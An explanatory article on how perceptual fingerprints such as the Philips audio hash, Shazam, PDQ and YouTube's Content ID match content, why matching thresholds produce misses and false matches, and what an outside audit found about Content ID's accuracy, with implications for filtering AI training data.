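# Errors in fingerprint-based content matching, and what they mean for filtering AI training data

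## What is a content fingerprint, and what counts as an error?

A content fingerprint, which engineers also call a perceptual hash, is a short code that software computes from how a recording, video or image sounds or looks. Two copies of one song get similar fingerprints even when their files differ. To find copies, a company collects the fingerprints of known works in a reference database and compares new material with them. The best-known system of this kind is Content ID, which YouTube launched in October 2007 to find uploads that contain other people's music or video. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, similarly finds copies of known photographs of child sexual abuse.

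Developers of AI models face a related task when they screen pre-training data, the very large body of text or images, mostly from the web, that a language model or image generator learns from before any fine-tuning. Some images are illegal to possess, above all those of child sexual abuse. Some works are under copyright, and their owners may object to the copying. Some text contains dangerous knowledge, such as methods for making biological weapons, which a developer may not want a model to learn. The screening tools overlap with those of Content ID and can make the same two kinds of error, missing material that should be removed and removing material that should be kept.

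### Why an exact hash is not enough

Computers could already recognise a file by a short code called a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a string of fixed length. If the function is well designed and the string has n bits, the probability that two different files share a hash is about 2⁻ⁿ, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Changing one pixel of a photograph produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, calls this the "avalanche effect".

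That is useful for checking that nobody has tampered with a software download, but nearly useless for finding copies of a song. *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System*, a 2002 paper by the Philips engineers Haitsma and Kalker, gave the example of the Rolling Stones' "Angie" on CD and as an MP3 file. The two sound the same to a listener, but their waveforms can differ a lot, so their cryptographic hashes have nothing in common.

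Haitsma and Kalker argue that no fingerprint function can give identical codes to all items that sound alike, because similarity to the ear is not transitive. X can sound like Y, and Y like Z, while X and Z sound different. For example, a song sped up fifty times, each time by an inaudible amount, can end up sounding different from the original. If X and Y had equal codes, and Y and Z had equal codes, then X and Z would have equal codes too. The codes of similar items can therefore only be close, and someone has to choose how close is close enough. Haitsma and Kalker's condition on a fingerprint function F and a threshold T is that, with very high probability, ‖F(X) − F(Y)‖ ≤ T when X and Y are similar, and ‖F(X) − F(Y)‖ > T when they are not. Because this is not guaranteed for every pair, similar items can still differ by more than T, and dissimilar items by T or less.

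Ofcom's paper describes a simplified fingerprint for images. An algorithm shrinks a photograph, turns it grey and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for each that is darker, which produces a 25-bit code. Resizing or recompressing the photograph hardly changes which squares are bright, so the code stays nearly the same, as a fingerprint should. But the code discards nearly everything else about the photograph, so any other photograph with the same layout of light and dark gets the same code, whatever it shows. Ofcom gives the example that two very different pictures of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may.

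### One upload, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a holiday video with a pop song playing in the background. The record company has already sent YouTube a reference file of the song, along with its title and details of who owns it in each country. According to YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report*, YouTube makes fingerprints from such files and automatically scans uploads against them. YouTube keeps the inner workings of this system, Content ID, secret, so this section uses the published Philips design to explain the middle steps.

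The software first extracts the fingerprint. It cuts the sound into overlapping frames, one every 11.6 milliseconds, and measures the energy in 33 frequency bands between 300 and 2,000 Hz. For each frame n and each pair of neighbouring bands m and m+1, it stores one bit. If D(n, m) is the energy gap between the two bands in frame n (the energy of band m minus that of band m+1), the bit is 1 if

D(n, m) − D(n−1, m) > 0

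and 0 otherwise. In words, the bit records whether the energy gap between the two bands has grown since the previous frame. Haitsma and Kalker chose this quantity because its sign survived many kinds of processing in their experiments. Each frame gives 32 bits, and 256 frames, about three seconds of sound, give a block of 8,192.

Next comes the search. A database of 10,000 songs holds about 250 million of these 32-bit pieces, and trying the block at every position would have taken a PC of the time some 20 minutes. Haitsma and Kalker took a shortcut. They assumed that at least one of the 256 pieces had come through undamaged, looked up the places in the database where one of the pieces occurs exactly, and compared the whole block only there. That cut the work to about 300 comparisons and 1.5 milliseconds. It also opened a second route to a miss: if noise has damaged every piece, the right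 song may never come up for comparison at all. (They reduced the problem by also trying variants of each piece with its least reliable bits flipped.)

The software then counts the bits that differ and compares the count with the threshold. Haitsma and Kalker set the threshold at 35%, so two fingerprints matched if they differed in fewer than 2,867 bits. An MP3 copy of Carl Orff's "O Fortuna" differed from the original in 7.8% of bits, so it counted as a match.

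If the song behind the holiday video matches, Content ID makes a claim, which is the rights holder's assertion that the upload contains its work. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three possible results: YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it for the owner's benefit, or tracks its viewing figures. The owner chooses the result in advance and can vary it by country. The owner can also require a minimum match, which YouTube's *Best practices for references* describes as a length or percentage of the upload or of the reference file. What happens to the video therefore depends on two cut-offs, one for how similar the sound must be and one for how much of it must match. The video's format can also override the owner's choice. Under YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a vertical video of one to three minutes with an active claim stays blocked even if the owner asked only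 for advertising.

### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a copy that the system does not flag. A false match, or false positive, is a hit between two items that are not the same work. For example, a hypothetical filter might check a million uploads, of which 1,000 contain a work in the database.

| | Contains a known work | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 999 (false matches) | 1,949 |
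| Not flagged | 50 (misses) | 998,001 | 998,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of target items, those the filter should flag, that it does flag, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, here 950 of 1,949, or about 49%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the filter flags only one in a thousand of the uploads it should leave alone. This happens because the base rate, the share of target items in everything the filter checks, is only 0.1%. If 100,000 of a million uploads contained a known work, the same filter would produce 95,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, and precision would rise to 99%.

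A bare "false positive rate" can therefore mean very different things. For the filter in the table, it is 0.1% as a share of innocent uploads and 51% as a share of flags. "Accuracy" is an even worse measure, because a filter that never flagged anything would get 99.9% of its decisions right, compared with 99.895% for this one. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, make this objection to vendors' accuracy claims and recommend precision and recall instead. They add that precision matters most when a wrong hit would do serious harm, and recall when a miss would.

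British regulation now uses the same terms. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend that certain online services use fingerprints to look for intimate images shared without consent, and strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Ofcom gives no figure, but says a service should consider how common such images are on it (the base rate), what share of its hits are false, and how well its later checks catch the false ones. The service should record how it struck the balance and review it at least every six months. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) sets the starting date as 30 September 2026.

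### Three sources of over-blocking

The table counts a flag as correct whenever the upload contains the work. This test is too lenient for judging whether the upload should have stayed up. Over-blocking means restricting or removing material that should have been left alone, and it can happen even when the match is correct.

The simplest source of error is a false match, in which the system picks the wrong work. For example, a cellist might upload her own slow warm-up exercise, three seconds of which resemble a drone on a film soundtrack. The film studio then receives a claim on her video, even though it contains none of the studio's material. False matches can happen without malice. Ofcom shows two unrelated, unmanipulated photographs to which Apple's NeuralHash gave the same fingerprint. To reduce false matches, YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* bars rights holders from using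 karaoke versions and sound-alike recordings as references.

Bad reference data are a separate problem. For example, a record company might deliver an album that includes a recording from 1910, long out of copyright, and a teacher might upload the same recording. The fingerprints correctly match, but the company has no right to claim the recording. An owner's right may also have expired, or someone may have filed the wrong recording under a song's title. YouTube tells partners not to submit public-domain recordings, freely licensed works, production loops or anything they license non-exclusively, all of which other people may lawfully use. It relies on partners to follow this rule. The music professor Ulrich Kaiser received a claim less than three minutes after uploading a video with background music that was in the public domain under German law, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID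 Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads (Updated)*. The claim came from bad rights data if Content ID matched the recording Kaiser used, or from a false match if it confused that recording with a newer performance of the piece. The uploader sees a claim in both cases. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues name incomplete or unverified rights data as a frequent cause of wrong flags.

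Lists of illegal images have this weakness too, and outsiders can hardly check them, since possessing the originals may be a crime. Under Ofcom's 2026 measures, services should try to get wrong entries removed. But a harmless photograph can be flagged because the entry is wrong or because the match is. A moderator's finding that a flagged photograph is harmless therefore counts against the entry only if the two fingerprints appear to be exactly the same. If they are merely close, the entry may be correct and the photograph may only resemble the listed image.

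Over-blocking can also occur when both the match and the data are right, because the use is lawful or harmless. Suppose a critic shows forty seconds of a film to analyze its editing. The system correctly identifies the scene as the studio's, but the law may well allow the quotation. In the United States, courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A fingerprint system can measure little besides the amount. YouTube tells uploaders that automated systems like Content ID "can't decide fair use". Zack, in *Content ID and Fair Use*, writing as a YouTube product manager, explained that rights holders use the length of the match as a stand-in for context. Zack acknowledged the limits of this approach by describing two videos that Content ID might treat identically, one of a baby dancing to a minute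 of a pop song and one of a lecturer on copyright law playing the same minute.

A better fingerprint reduces only false matches. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false matches, 60 rest on bad data and 40 hit lawful uses. A flawless fingerprint would prevent the 20 false matches but not the other 100 mistaken claims. It might even add to those, because a more sensitive system also finds short or distorted quotations that an older one missed. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach likewise conclude in *Algorithmic content moderation* that improvements in making and detecting fingerprints do not necessarily make Content ID better at judging actual infringement. Correcting bad data requires checking who owns what, and recognising lawful uses requires somebody to look at the context.

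The distinction also changes the statistics. If 100 of the 950 correct matches in the table came from bad data or flagged lawful uses, precision in finding copies would still be 49%, but precision in finding uploads that deserved a flag would fall to 44%. Published error rates are hard to compare unless the reader knows which kinds of error each one includes.

### Matching known items and classifying new ones

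Matching can find only what somebody has already put in the database. After the terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook could not match copies of the attacker's video until it had added the first fingerprint. Within hours it added fingerprints of about 800 versions, because people kept posting altered copies. According to figures that Gorwa and colleagues cite, users tried to upload the video about 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts at upload.

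A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as nudity or hate speech. The operator flags whatever scores above a threshold. Because a classifier doesn't need a list of known items, it can catch a photograph that nobody has seen before. It can also confuse things that look alike; Shenkman and colleagues give the example of chihuahuas and blueberry muffins. A classifier hit on something outside the category also counts as a false match. Wrongly labelled training examples are the equivalent of bad reference data. A cruder tool for text is the blocklist, a list of words or addresses whose presence causes a document to be removed or examined further. A blocklist that searches for strings of letters will wrongly flag "association" because the word starts with a swear word.

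Developers who screen pre-training data need both matching and classifiers. Matching suits known illegal images and copies of known books or songs. Classifiers are needed for new illegal images and for most dangerous knowledge, since nobody can list in advance every paragraph that might teach a reader to make a weapon. They can over-block for the same reasons as matching. A classifier for dangerous biology makes a false match if it flags a history of smallpox vaccination that contains no hazardous method. If it flags a biosafety manual that describes such a method to teach laboratory staff how to avoid an accident, the match is correct, but the score can't determine whether developers should remove the manual.

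## Why does every matching threshold leave errors on both sides?

In practice, some copies differ from the original more than some unrelated works do, so no matching threshold can separate the two groups without errors. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more copies, and a looser one does the reverse. How serious the problem is depends on how the differences are distributed within each group and on how many comparisons the system makes.

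### Two curves and one threshold

*Modeling Audio Fingerprints* (Doets, 2010), a doctoral thesis on the Philips system, plots one curve for the distances between recordings and their distorted copies, and another for the distances between unrelated recordings. The miss rate is the share of the first curve that lies beyond the threshold, and the false-match rate is the share of the second that lies within it.

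The table below gives an example for the Philips fingerprint, which matches two three-second blocks of sound if fewer than 35% of their 8,192 bits differ. The figures for unrelated recordings come from Haitsma and Kalker's formula, explained below. The copies are hypothetical. They are badly degraded and differ from their originals in 33% of bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. (For four songs sent over a mobile phone connection with poor reception, Haitsma and Kalker measured 25% to 32%.)

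| Threshold | Copies missed | Chance that two unrelated blocks match |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 35% | 31% | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 40% | 4% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 45% | 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |

At a threshold of 40%, the system misses few copies and confuses fewer than one unrelated pair in a billion. But a database of 10,000 songs has about 250 million positions where a clip could match, so a search that tried them all would find 0.2 chance matches per clip on average. Raising the threshold to 45% would increase that to more than 300,000. Lowering it to 35% almost eliminates chance matches, but the system then misses nearly a third of these copies.

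Engineers know the distances between unrelated recordings much better than the distances between copies, because they can measure the former by drawing pairs at random, while the latter depend on what people have done to the copies. Doets writes that designers therefore typically choose a false-match rate and set the threshold to achieve it. That threshold also determines the miss rate, which can be higher than they expect. Haitsma and Kalker tested distortions on excerpts from only four songs. Six, Bressan and Leman, in *A case for reproducibility in MIR*, rebuilt their system and ran 1,000 three-second queries per distortion against 10,000 tracks. The rebuilt system found 99.8% of ordinary MP3 copies but only 47% of clips compressed with GSM, a codec for mobile phone calls, although the original results had suggested that it would find all the GSM clips.

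A looser threshold would not necessarily have helped the system identify the phone clips. The system speeds up its search by guessing which bits are least reliable, and Six and colleagues concluded that these guesses were poor for the phone clips. The search often failed to reach the right song, so the system never applied the threshold to it.

A better fingerprint could in principle separate the two curves completely, but nobody has built one. Similarity to the ear is not transitive, which is why Haitsma and Kalker ruled out equal codes for all similar items. If a song is sped up in many inaudible steps, the first version should match the original and the last should not, so at some step a match must become a non-match, even though no listener can hear the difference between the two neighbouring versions. This makes some decisions near the threshold arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that errors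 are inevitable. "Within a distance T" is not a transitive relation either, so a threshold could still follow the human ear exactly. Ofcom defines a flawless perceptual hash as one that judges every similar and every dissimilar pair correctly, and knows of none.

People also disagree about what counts as a copy. *Video fingerprinting*, a 2022 review by Allouche and Mitrea, quotes definitions of a "near-duplicate" video that range from the same footage with a new caption or border to separate films of one scene from different viewpoints. Two films of the same cyclist would be a correct match under the second definition and a false match under the first.

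### How Haitsma and Kalker calculated the false-match rate

If each bit of a fingerprint is an independent toss of a fair coin, two unrelated blocks of 8,192 bits differ in 4,096 bits on average, or 50%. The standard deviation is √(8,192 × ½ × ½), about 45 bits or 0.55%. The 35% threshold is 27 standard deviations below the average, and under a normal distribution the probability of a difference that small is about 10⁻¹⁶².

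But the bits are far from independent. Each frame of sound lasts 0.37 seconds and the next one starts only 11.6 milliseconds later, so neighbouring frames share 31/32 of their length and mostly produce the same bits. The designers had a good reason for this overlap. The frames of an uploaded clip rarely start at the same instants as those of the reference recording, and they can be as much as 5.8 milliseconds off. Hurley, Balado and colleagues (2007), in *Performance of Philips Audio Fingerprinting under Desynchronisation*, worked out how many bits this misalignment flips. If θ is the overlap between frames, the share of wrong bits is roughly

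(1/π) arccos[ sin((1 − θ)π) / ((1 − θ)π) ].

With the Philips overlap of 31/32, this comes to about 2%, while an overlap of 80% would give about 11%. The heavy overlap therefore prevents misses, but most bits then repeat those of the previous frame. Two unrelated songs that happen to agree at one moment will probably keep agreeing for several frames, which makes unusually small distances more common.

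Haitsma and Kalker derived the size of this effect. If a bit has probability q of being the same in the next frame, and a = 2q − 1, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √((1 + a²)/(1 − a²)). They then measured it directly on 100,000 random pairs of blocks from a database of 10,000 songs. The standard deviation was 1.48%, nearly three times the 0.55% expected from coin tosses. (A factor of 3 corresponds to bits that stay the same from one frame to the next about 95% of the time.) They put the 3 into the formula for the false-match rate:

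P = ½ erfc[ (1 − 2α)√n / (3√2) ]

Here n is the number of bits, α is the threshold as a fraction, and erfc is a standard function that gives the area in the tails of a normal distribution. For n = 8,192 and α = 0.35, the result is ½ erfc(6.4), or about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. The paper gives 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰, but the difference is too small to matter here. Tripling the standard deviation raised the estimated false-match rate by more than 140 orders of magnitude. With the larger standard deviation, the 8,192 bits carry only about as much evidence as 900 independent bits.

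The corrected figure is still an extrapolation. A sample of 100,000 pairs can reveal events that happen once in several thousand comparisons, but it provides almost no evidence about events with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The measured distances followed the normal curve closely down to about 45%. Below that, Haitsma and Kalker saw some outliers, which they attributed to too little data. The threshold is much lower, at 35%, so the tiny false-match rate depends on the normal curve also holding at distances nobody had measured.

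### Shazam's method and video fingerprints

In *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003), Wang, an engineer at the music-recognition company Shazam, described the company's different approach. The software keeps only a recording's peaks, the points in time and frequency with more energy than everything around them. It pairs each peak with several nearby ones and turns each pair into a code made up of the two frequencies and the time between them. It then looks up every code from the clip in the database. For each song that contains some of the codes, it subtracts each code's time in the clip from its time in the song. If the clip comes from that song, many codes give the same difference, while in a wrong song the differences are scattered. The score is the number of codes that give the same difference.

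Pairing the peaks makes searching about 10,000 times faster, but a pair is less likely to survive noise than a single peak. If a peak survives with probability p, a given pair survives with a probability of only about p². Linking each peak to about ten others makes up for most of this loss. The method can also find a match after losing most of its codes. Wang found that 1% to 2% of the codes were enough to match a very noisy 15-second clip.

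Shazam's threshold comes from observed scores. Wang collects the scores that wrong songs receive, estimates how high the best wrong score will be in a database of a given size, and sets the threshold to limit false matches to a chosen rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. This is safer than using a formula for bits, because it is based on real music and accounts for the size of the database. The trade-off remains, and Wang calls the permitted share of false positives a design parameter, chosen to suit the application.

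Matching videos requires combining many frames into one decision. TMK+PDQF, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, converts a video to 15 frames a second, describes each frame by a list of numbers, and averages these lists over time. It first compares the plain averages of two videos. If their similarity reaches 0.7, it compares a second set of averages, weighted so that they also reflect the order of events, and again requires 0.7. The second test can remove false matches that passed the first, but it can also reject true copies. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports tests for the Australian Federal Police in which the software did well when only the compression, format or size had changed, and worse when the picture or timing had.

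Averaging over a whole video works best when the copy is as long as the original. PyPI's *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash* describes an alternative, vPDQ, that compares individual frames and can therefore find a short clip inside a longer video. This requires many more comparisons, and each one could produce a false match.

### What happens in a large collection

Suppose a developer wants to screen 5 billion items against 1 million references, with a false-match rate of one in a trillion per comparison. That makes 5 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons and about 5,000 false matches. If the collection contains 1,000 true targets and the system catches 80% of them, it flags about 5,800 items, of which 800 are targets. Precision is 14%, so about six flags in seven are wrong. The next table changes one number at a time.

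| Change | False matches | Targets caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 800 | 14% |
| 10 million references | 50,000 | 800 | 1.6% |
| 500 million items, still with 1,000 targets | 500 | 800 | 62% |
| False-match rate of one in 10 trillion | 500 | 800 | 62% |
| 10,000 targets | 5,000 | 8,000 | 62% |
| Recall of 99% | 5,000 | 990 | 17% |

Better recall hardly improves precision, because the false matches outnumber the targets to begin with. A longer reference list lowers precision unless the new references also find new targets, which in practice some of them should. Precision depends more on how the base rate compares with the chance that an innocent item matches anything on the list than on the size of the collection. In the starting case, one item in 5 million is a target, while one innocent item in a million gets a false match. At the same rates, a collection of 500 million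 items would contain 100 targets, and the system would catch 80 of them and make 500 false matches, so precision would again be 14%.

This is a stricter test than the one engineers use for a single search. Doets shows that if f is the false-match rate and N the number of references, the chance that a search produces no false match is (1 − f)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−Nf). A usable system therefore needs Nf to be much smaller than 1. In the example Nf is one in a million, which is excellent for identifying a song on the radio but poor for a search in which almost every item is innocent. N can also be larger than it looks, because it counts fragments rather than works. A three-minute song contains 355 overlapping three-second fragments if a new one starts every half-second.

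The threshold controls both recall and the false-match rate, so an operator can't change those numbers in the table separately. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false-match rate to one in 10 trillion but lowers recall from 80% to 70%. The system now catches 700 targets instead of 800 and makes 500 false matches instead of 5,000, so precision rises to 58%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to a flagged item. A developer who deletes 5,000 harmless pictures from 5 billion loses only one in a million, and may prefer the looser threshold because it catches 100 more targets. For a service that reports the owners of flagged pictures to the police, 5,000 false matches would do serious harm.

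### Why real data break the independence assumption

Multiplying the number of items by the number of references and the false-match rate gives the correct average number of false matches, even if the comparisons aren't independent, as long as the rate is a true average over all the pairs compared. Engineers rely on independence when they calculate the rate as if bits were coin tosses, or when they measure it on random pairs and assume that other pairs behave the same way. The formula e^(−Nf) also treats every comparison as independent. Real collections depart from these assumptions because many works in them are related.

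Different music tracks often share material. By Haitsma and Kalker's formula, a clip with no copy in a 10,000-song database should produce a chance match about once in 50 billion searches. But Six and colleagues had up to three false positives in each round of about 1,100 queries, because some tracks in the database were duplicates of others or contained passages sampled from them. Wang likewise writes that when Shazam's users reported a false match, the software had often found a real case of sampling or plagiarism. These matches were in a sense correct, because the sound was the same, but a filter that acts on the name attached to the reference will still send a claim to the wrong owner.

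PDQ, Facebook's fingerprint for images, has 256 bits, and its developers suggest treating a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a confident match. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would come that close with a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. But Dalins and colleagues checked how often each bit was 1 in several large sets of images and found that some bits favored one value, especially within a single type of material. They give the example of passport photographs, which all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. Two pictures of the same type therefore tend to agree on more bits than two pictures drawn at random from the web. The bias was smaller when the sets were combined, so a test on a broad mixture of images can make a fingerprint look safer than it is for one kind of picture. Nearly blank images are also more likely to falsely match one another,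 Ofcom explains, so PDQ calculates a quality score to identify them.

Related works also make false matches cluster. One nearly blank picture on a reference list may match thousands of blank pictures in a collection, while most other references match nothing by mistake. When false matches average 5,000, a few references may therefore cause most of them. A small trial could easily miss these references, but once an operator has found them, removing them may get rid of most of the errors.

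### Short clips, covers and changes of speed

Short clips are harder to match because they supply less evidence. If the Philips system used 1.5 seconds of sound instead of three, it would have half as many bits to compare, and the distances between unrelated recordings would spread out by a factor of √2. At the same 35% threshold, the estimated false-match rate would rise from 7 × 10⁻²⁰ to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. A search of all 250 million positions in the 10,000-song database would then give a chance match for about one clip in 50. To restore the old rate, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 29%. Lowering it would raise the share of misses among the degraded copies in the first table from 31% to about 85%, even if the shorter clips were no more distorted than the longer ones.

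Wang's tests show the same effect for Shazam. They used noise recorded in a pub and a database of 10,000 tracks. The software recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music, but it recognised half of the five-second clips only when the noise was no more than about twice as powerful. This is a problem for copyright filters because people often quote only a few seconds of a work. A rule that ignores very short matches avoids many false claims, but it also lets short copies through.

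Loosening the threshold is not a good way to find cover versions. A cover has the same tune and words as the original, but it is a new recording with its own timing, voices and instruments. Doets points out that even the same artist performing the same song twice produces two distinct fingerprints. Wang did not expect Shazam's method to work for live recordings, and reports that it could tell apart performances that sound virtually identical to a listener. This is useful for a service that names the recording on the radio, but a songwriter who wants to find every performance of a song would count an unmatched cover as a miss. Because the fingerprint records details of the sound that two performances don't share, a system with a looser threshold would start matching unrelated songs before it reliably found covers. Finding covers requires a fingerprint that describes the melody or harmony instead,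 and such a fingerprint has more trouble distinguishing songs that legitimately use the same tune.

Playing a recording faster changes both its timing and its pitch. Its frames then no longer cover the same stretches of sound as the original's, and energy moves from one frequency band into another. The Philips fingerprint worked much better when only the tempo changed. In tests by Six and colleagues, the system found 84% to 88% of clips at the smaller of two speed changes and none at the larger, although a listener would have recognised the songs easily.

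Haitsma and Kalker suggest correcting for speed before the comparison, for example by trying a range of possible speeds. Dalins and colleagues tested a similar remedy for pictures, in which PDQ computes extra fingerprints for rotated and mirrored versions. They warn that the extra fingerprints slow the search and make false matches more likely. A system that tries ten versions of every item makes ten times as many comparisons, which in the example with 5 billion items could mean up to 50,000 false matches instead of 5,000. The operator could tighten the threshold to compensate, but the system would then miss some ordinary copies it used to catch.

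## How accurate is YouTube's Content ID when it is tested from outside?

YouTube does not publish how often Content ID misses a copy or claims the wrong one. Its published figures count claims, so they leave out copies that nobody notices. To measure the errors, someone outside the company has to upload music whose ownership they already know and check whether Content ID claims it. Ulrich Kaiser, the music professor whose background music drew a claim within minutes, tried this on a small scale in 2018. He opened a second account for out-of-copyright music, and Content ID soon claimed pieces by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, TorrentFreak reported.

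A group of economists and lawyers has since done the same with more than 15,000 uploads. *Out of Tune?* (Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, 2025), a public abstract, reports that Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and failed to flag 45% of those it should have flagged. The details come from *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft whose more detailed figures may still change.

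### Recording first, melody second

A song usually carries two rights. One covers the composition and mostly belongs to the composer or a music publisher. The other covers a particular recording and mostly belongs to a record label. A new recording of a Bach suite is therefore in copyright even though the suite is not.

According to a Google patent that Arnórsson and colleagues describe, Content ID first compares the sound of an upload with the recordings in its reference database, a step called Audio ID. If it finds no matching recording, it goes on to Melody ID, which computes a fingerprint from the tune and can in principle recognise a cover version. One upload can still receive several claims, because different owners have separate entries in the database. For example, Sony might claim the recording and the publisher Warner Chappell the composition.

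However, the database contains only recordings, and a questioner raised this when Bechtold presented the audit at a 2025 conference. According to notes by the legal scholar Tushnet (2025, *IPSC*), Bechtold agreed that Content ID always analyses a recording but left open whether it can derive the composition from one.

Neither step establishes who owns the music, so YouTube relies on what rights holders tell it. A publisher claims a composition by pointing to a recording of it and declaring ownership of the composition. YouTube does not require an expiry date. The owner is supposed to update the entry when the work falls out of copyright. Otherwise, the claims continue until uploaders dispute them.

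### 15,740 blank videos

The team prepared 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a piece of music, and kept them private. They also intercepted the data YouTube sends to an uploader's browser, which showed whether Content ID had finished scanning each video. A video without a claim was therefore one that Content ID had checked and let through.

The first group was 4,000 commercial tracks, all in copyright. The team uploaded a 30-second Spotify preview of each in December 2023. They drew the tracks from a pool of about 907,000 on Every Noise at Once, a website that sorts Spotify's music by genre, and spread the sample across Spotify's popularity scale. About 8% came from the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner. A perfect system with complete ownership data would flag all 4,000 tracks.

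It would flag none of the second group, which consists of 790 recordings of classical works composed between 1521 and 1921. The compositions are out of copyright, and the performers or publishers released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them. The recordings may still be under copyright, but YouTube's rules exclude such freely licensed works from Content ID. Nearly half of the recordings came from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and the rest came from collections by the pianists Bernd Krueger and Kimiko Ishizaka.

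A third group, of early twentieth-century compositions, tested whether claims respect national borders.

Arnórsson and colleagues measure two kinds of accuracy. Matching accuracy is the share of claims that name the work actually in the video. Enforcement accuracy concerns whether Content ID flags what it should and leaves the rest alone. The team did not test fair use. Their preliminary results were:

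| What the team examined | Correct result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 commercial tracks | All flagged | 2,186 flagged (55%) |
| Tracks from major labels | All flagged | About 90% flagged |
| Tracks from other labels | All flagged | About 50% flagged |
| 790 freely usable classical recordings | None flagged | 359 flagged (45%) |
| 641 claims on compositions free in the US but not in the EU | None covers the US | 315 cover the US (49%) |

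### Does a claim name the right music?

Of the 2,186 claims on commercial tracks, 97.9% named the right song. A program that compared titles and artists confirmed 1,989 of them, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, accepted 152 of the other 197. The team had told the model to count cover versions as matches, so the rate for the exact recording could be lower. But some apparent errors may be correct matches to reference files with the wrong title, which outsiders can't check because YouTube doesn't show them the reference audio.

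The classical recordings drew 417 claims, with some videos receiving more than one. In 92.6% of the claims, Content ID identified the right composition but the wrong recording. For example, a 1960s performance of a Bach suite might be claimed as a 2010 recording by someone else. Arnórsson and colleagues still count these claims as correct. They conclude that the matching technology is largely accurate and that most errors come from ownership data and the rules on who may use the system.

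For the classical group, this seems to understate the technology's errors. Of the 417 claims, 295 came from Audio ID, which is supposed to recognise a particular recording, but the claimed recordings were not in the videos. If Content ID mistook the museum's performance for a record label's performance of the same piece, that is a false match, and better ownership data would not prevent it, because the label may well own its recording. The team attribute the major labels' claims in this group mainly to mismatched recordings. Some of the other claims may come from bad data, if somebody had registered the museum's recording under another performer's name. The team could see only the names attached to the claims, so they can't fully separate the two causes.

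Wang's method for Shazam can tell different performances of the same piece apart. But Content ID also has to find copies that people have deliberately altered, and a system tolerant enough to do that may also match one pianist's recording to another's performance of the same score. Berkowitz (2022), in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, argues that copyright filters treat anything resembling a label's recording as that recording, and so can't allow for new performances of public-domain works, which make up nearly all of a classical musician's repertoire.

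Another part of the audit suggests how much alteration Audio ID tolerates. To test whether Content ID would claim a composition separately from its recording, the team had to stop it from recognising the recording. They removed high frequencies and altered the pitch, uploaded the result, and repeated this up to six times. Of 4,707 recordings, 1,820 eventually drew a Melody ID claim and 1,519 ended with no claim. The other 1,368, or 29%, still drew only Audio ID claims when the team stopped.

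### What a missing flag means

Content ID left 1,814 of the 4,000 commercial tracks unflagged. From outside, a track that the software failed to recognise looks the same as one for which it had no reference file. Arnórsson and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the gap the software could explain. They define α as the probability that it detects a piece of music when it has a usable reference. They could not measure α themselves, so they took a range from a 2007 study in which two Google engineers, Weinstein and Moreno, tested a similar algorithm. It detected about 90% of degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7% of full tracks. The adjusted rate of correct flags is

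(share of flags that name the right work × share of uploads flagged) / α.

The share of detectable uses that were correctly flagged is 0.979 × 0.5465 / 0.997, or 53.7%, for α = 0.997, and 59.5% for α = 0.90. Between 40.5% and 46.3% of detectable uses therefore got no correct flag. The same adjustment puts the rate of wrongful flagging in the classical group at 42.2% to 46.8%.

An old study of a related algorithm is a weak basis for precise figures, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If Content ID had held a reference for every track, it would have flagged about 3,600 of them even with a 10% miss rate, which is about 1,400 more than it actually flagged.

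The major labels provide a second check, because the team assumes they have supplied references for nearly everything they own. Roughly 10% of their tracks went unflagged, so if that assumption is right, the software missed at most about 10% of them in clean 30-second clips. About half of the equally long and clean clips from other labels went unflagged. There is no obvious reason for fingerprinting to work so much worse on a small label's music, so most of the difference probably comes from missing references or from owners who chose not to claim.

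Tracks are also more likely to be flagged if they are popular, especially those from independent labels. In the team's statistical model, going from the least to the most popular track on Spotify's scale raises the chance of a flag by 67 percentage points for an independent label but by only about 25 points for a major one, so the gap between the two is widest for obscure music. The sample also counts every track equally, but people presumably use popular songs in their videos far more often than obscure ones, so the share of real uploads that escape a claim is probably well below 45%.

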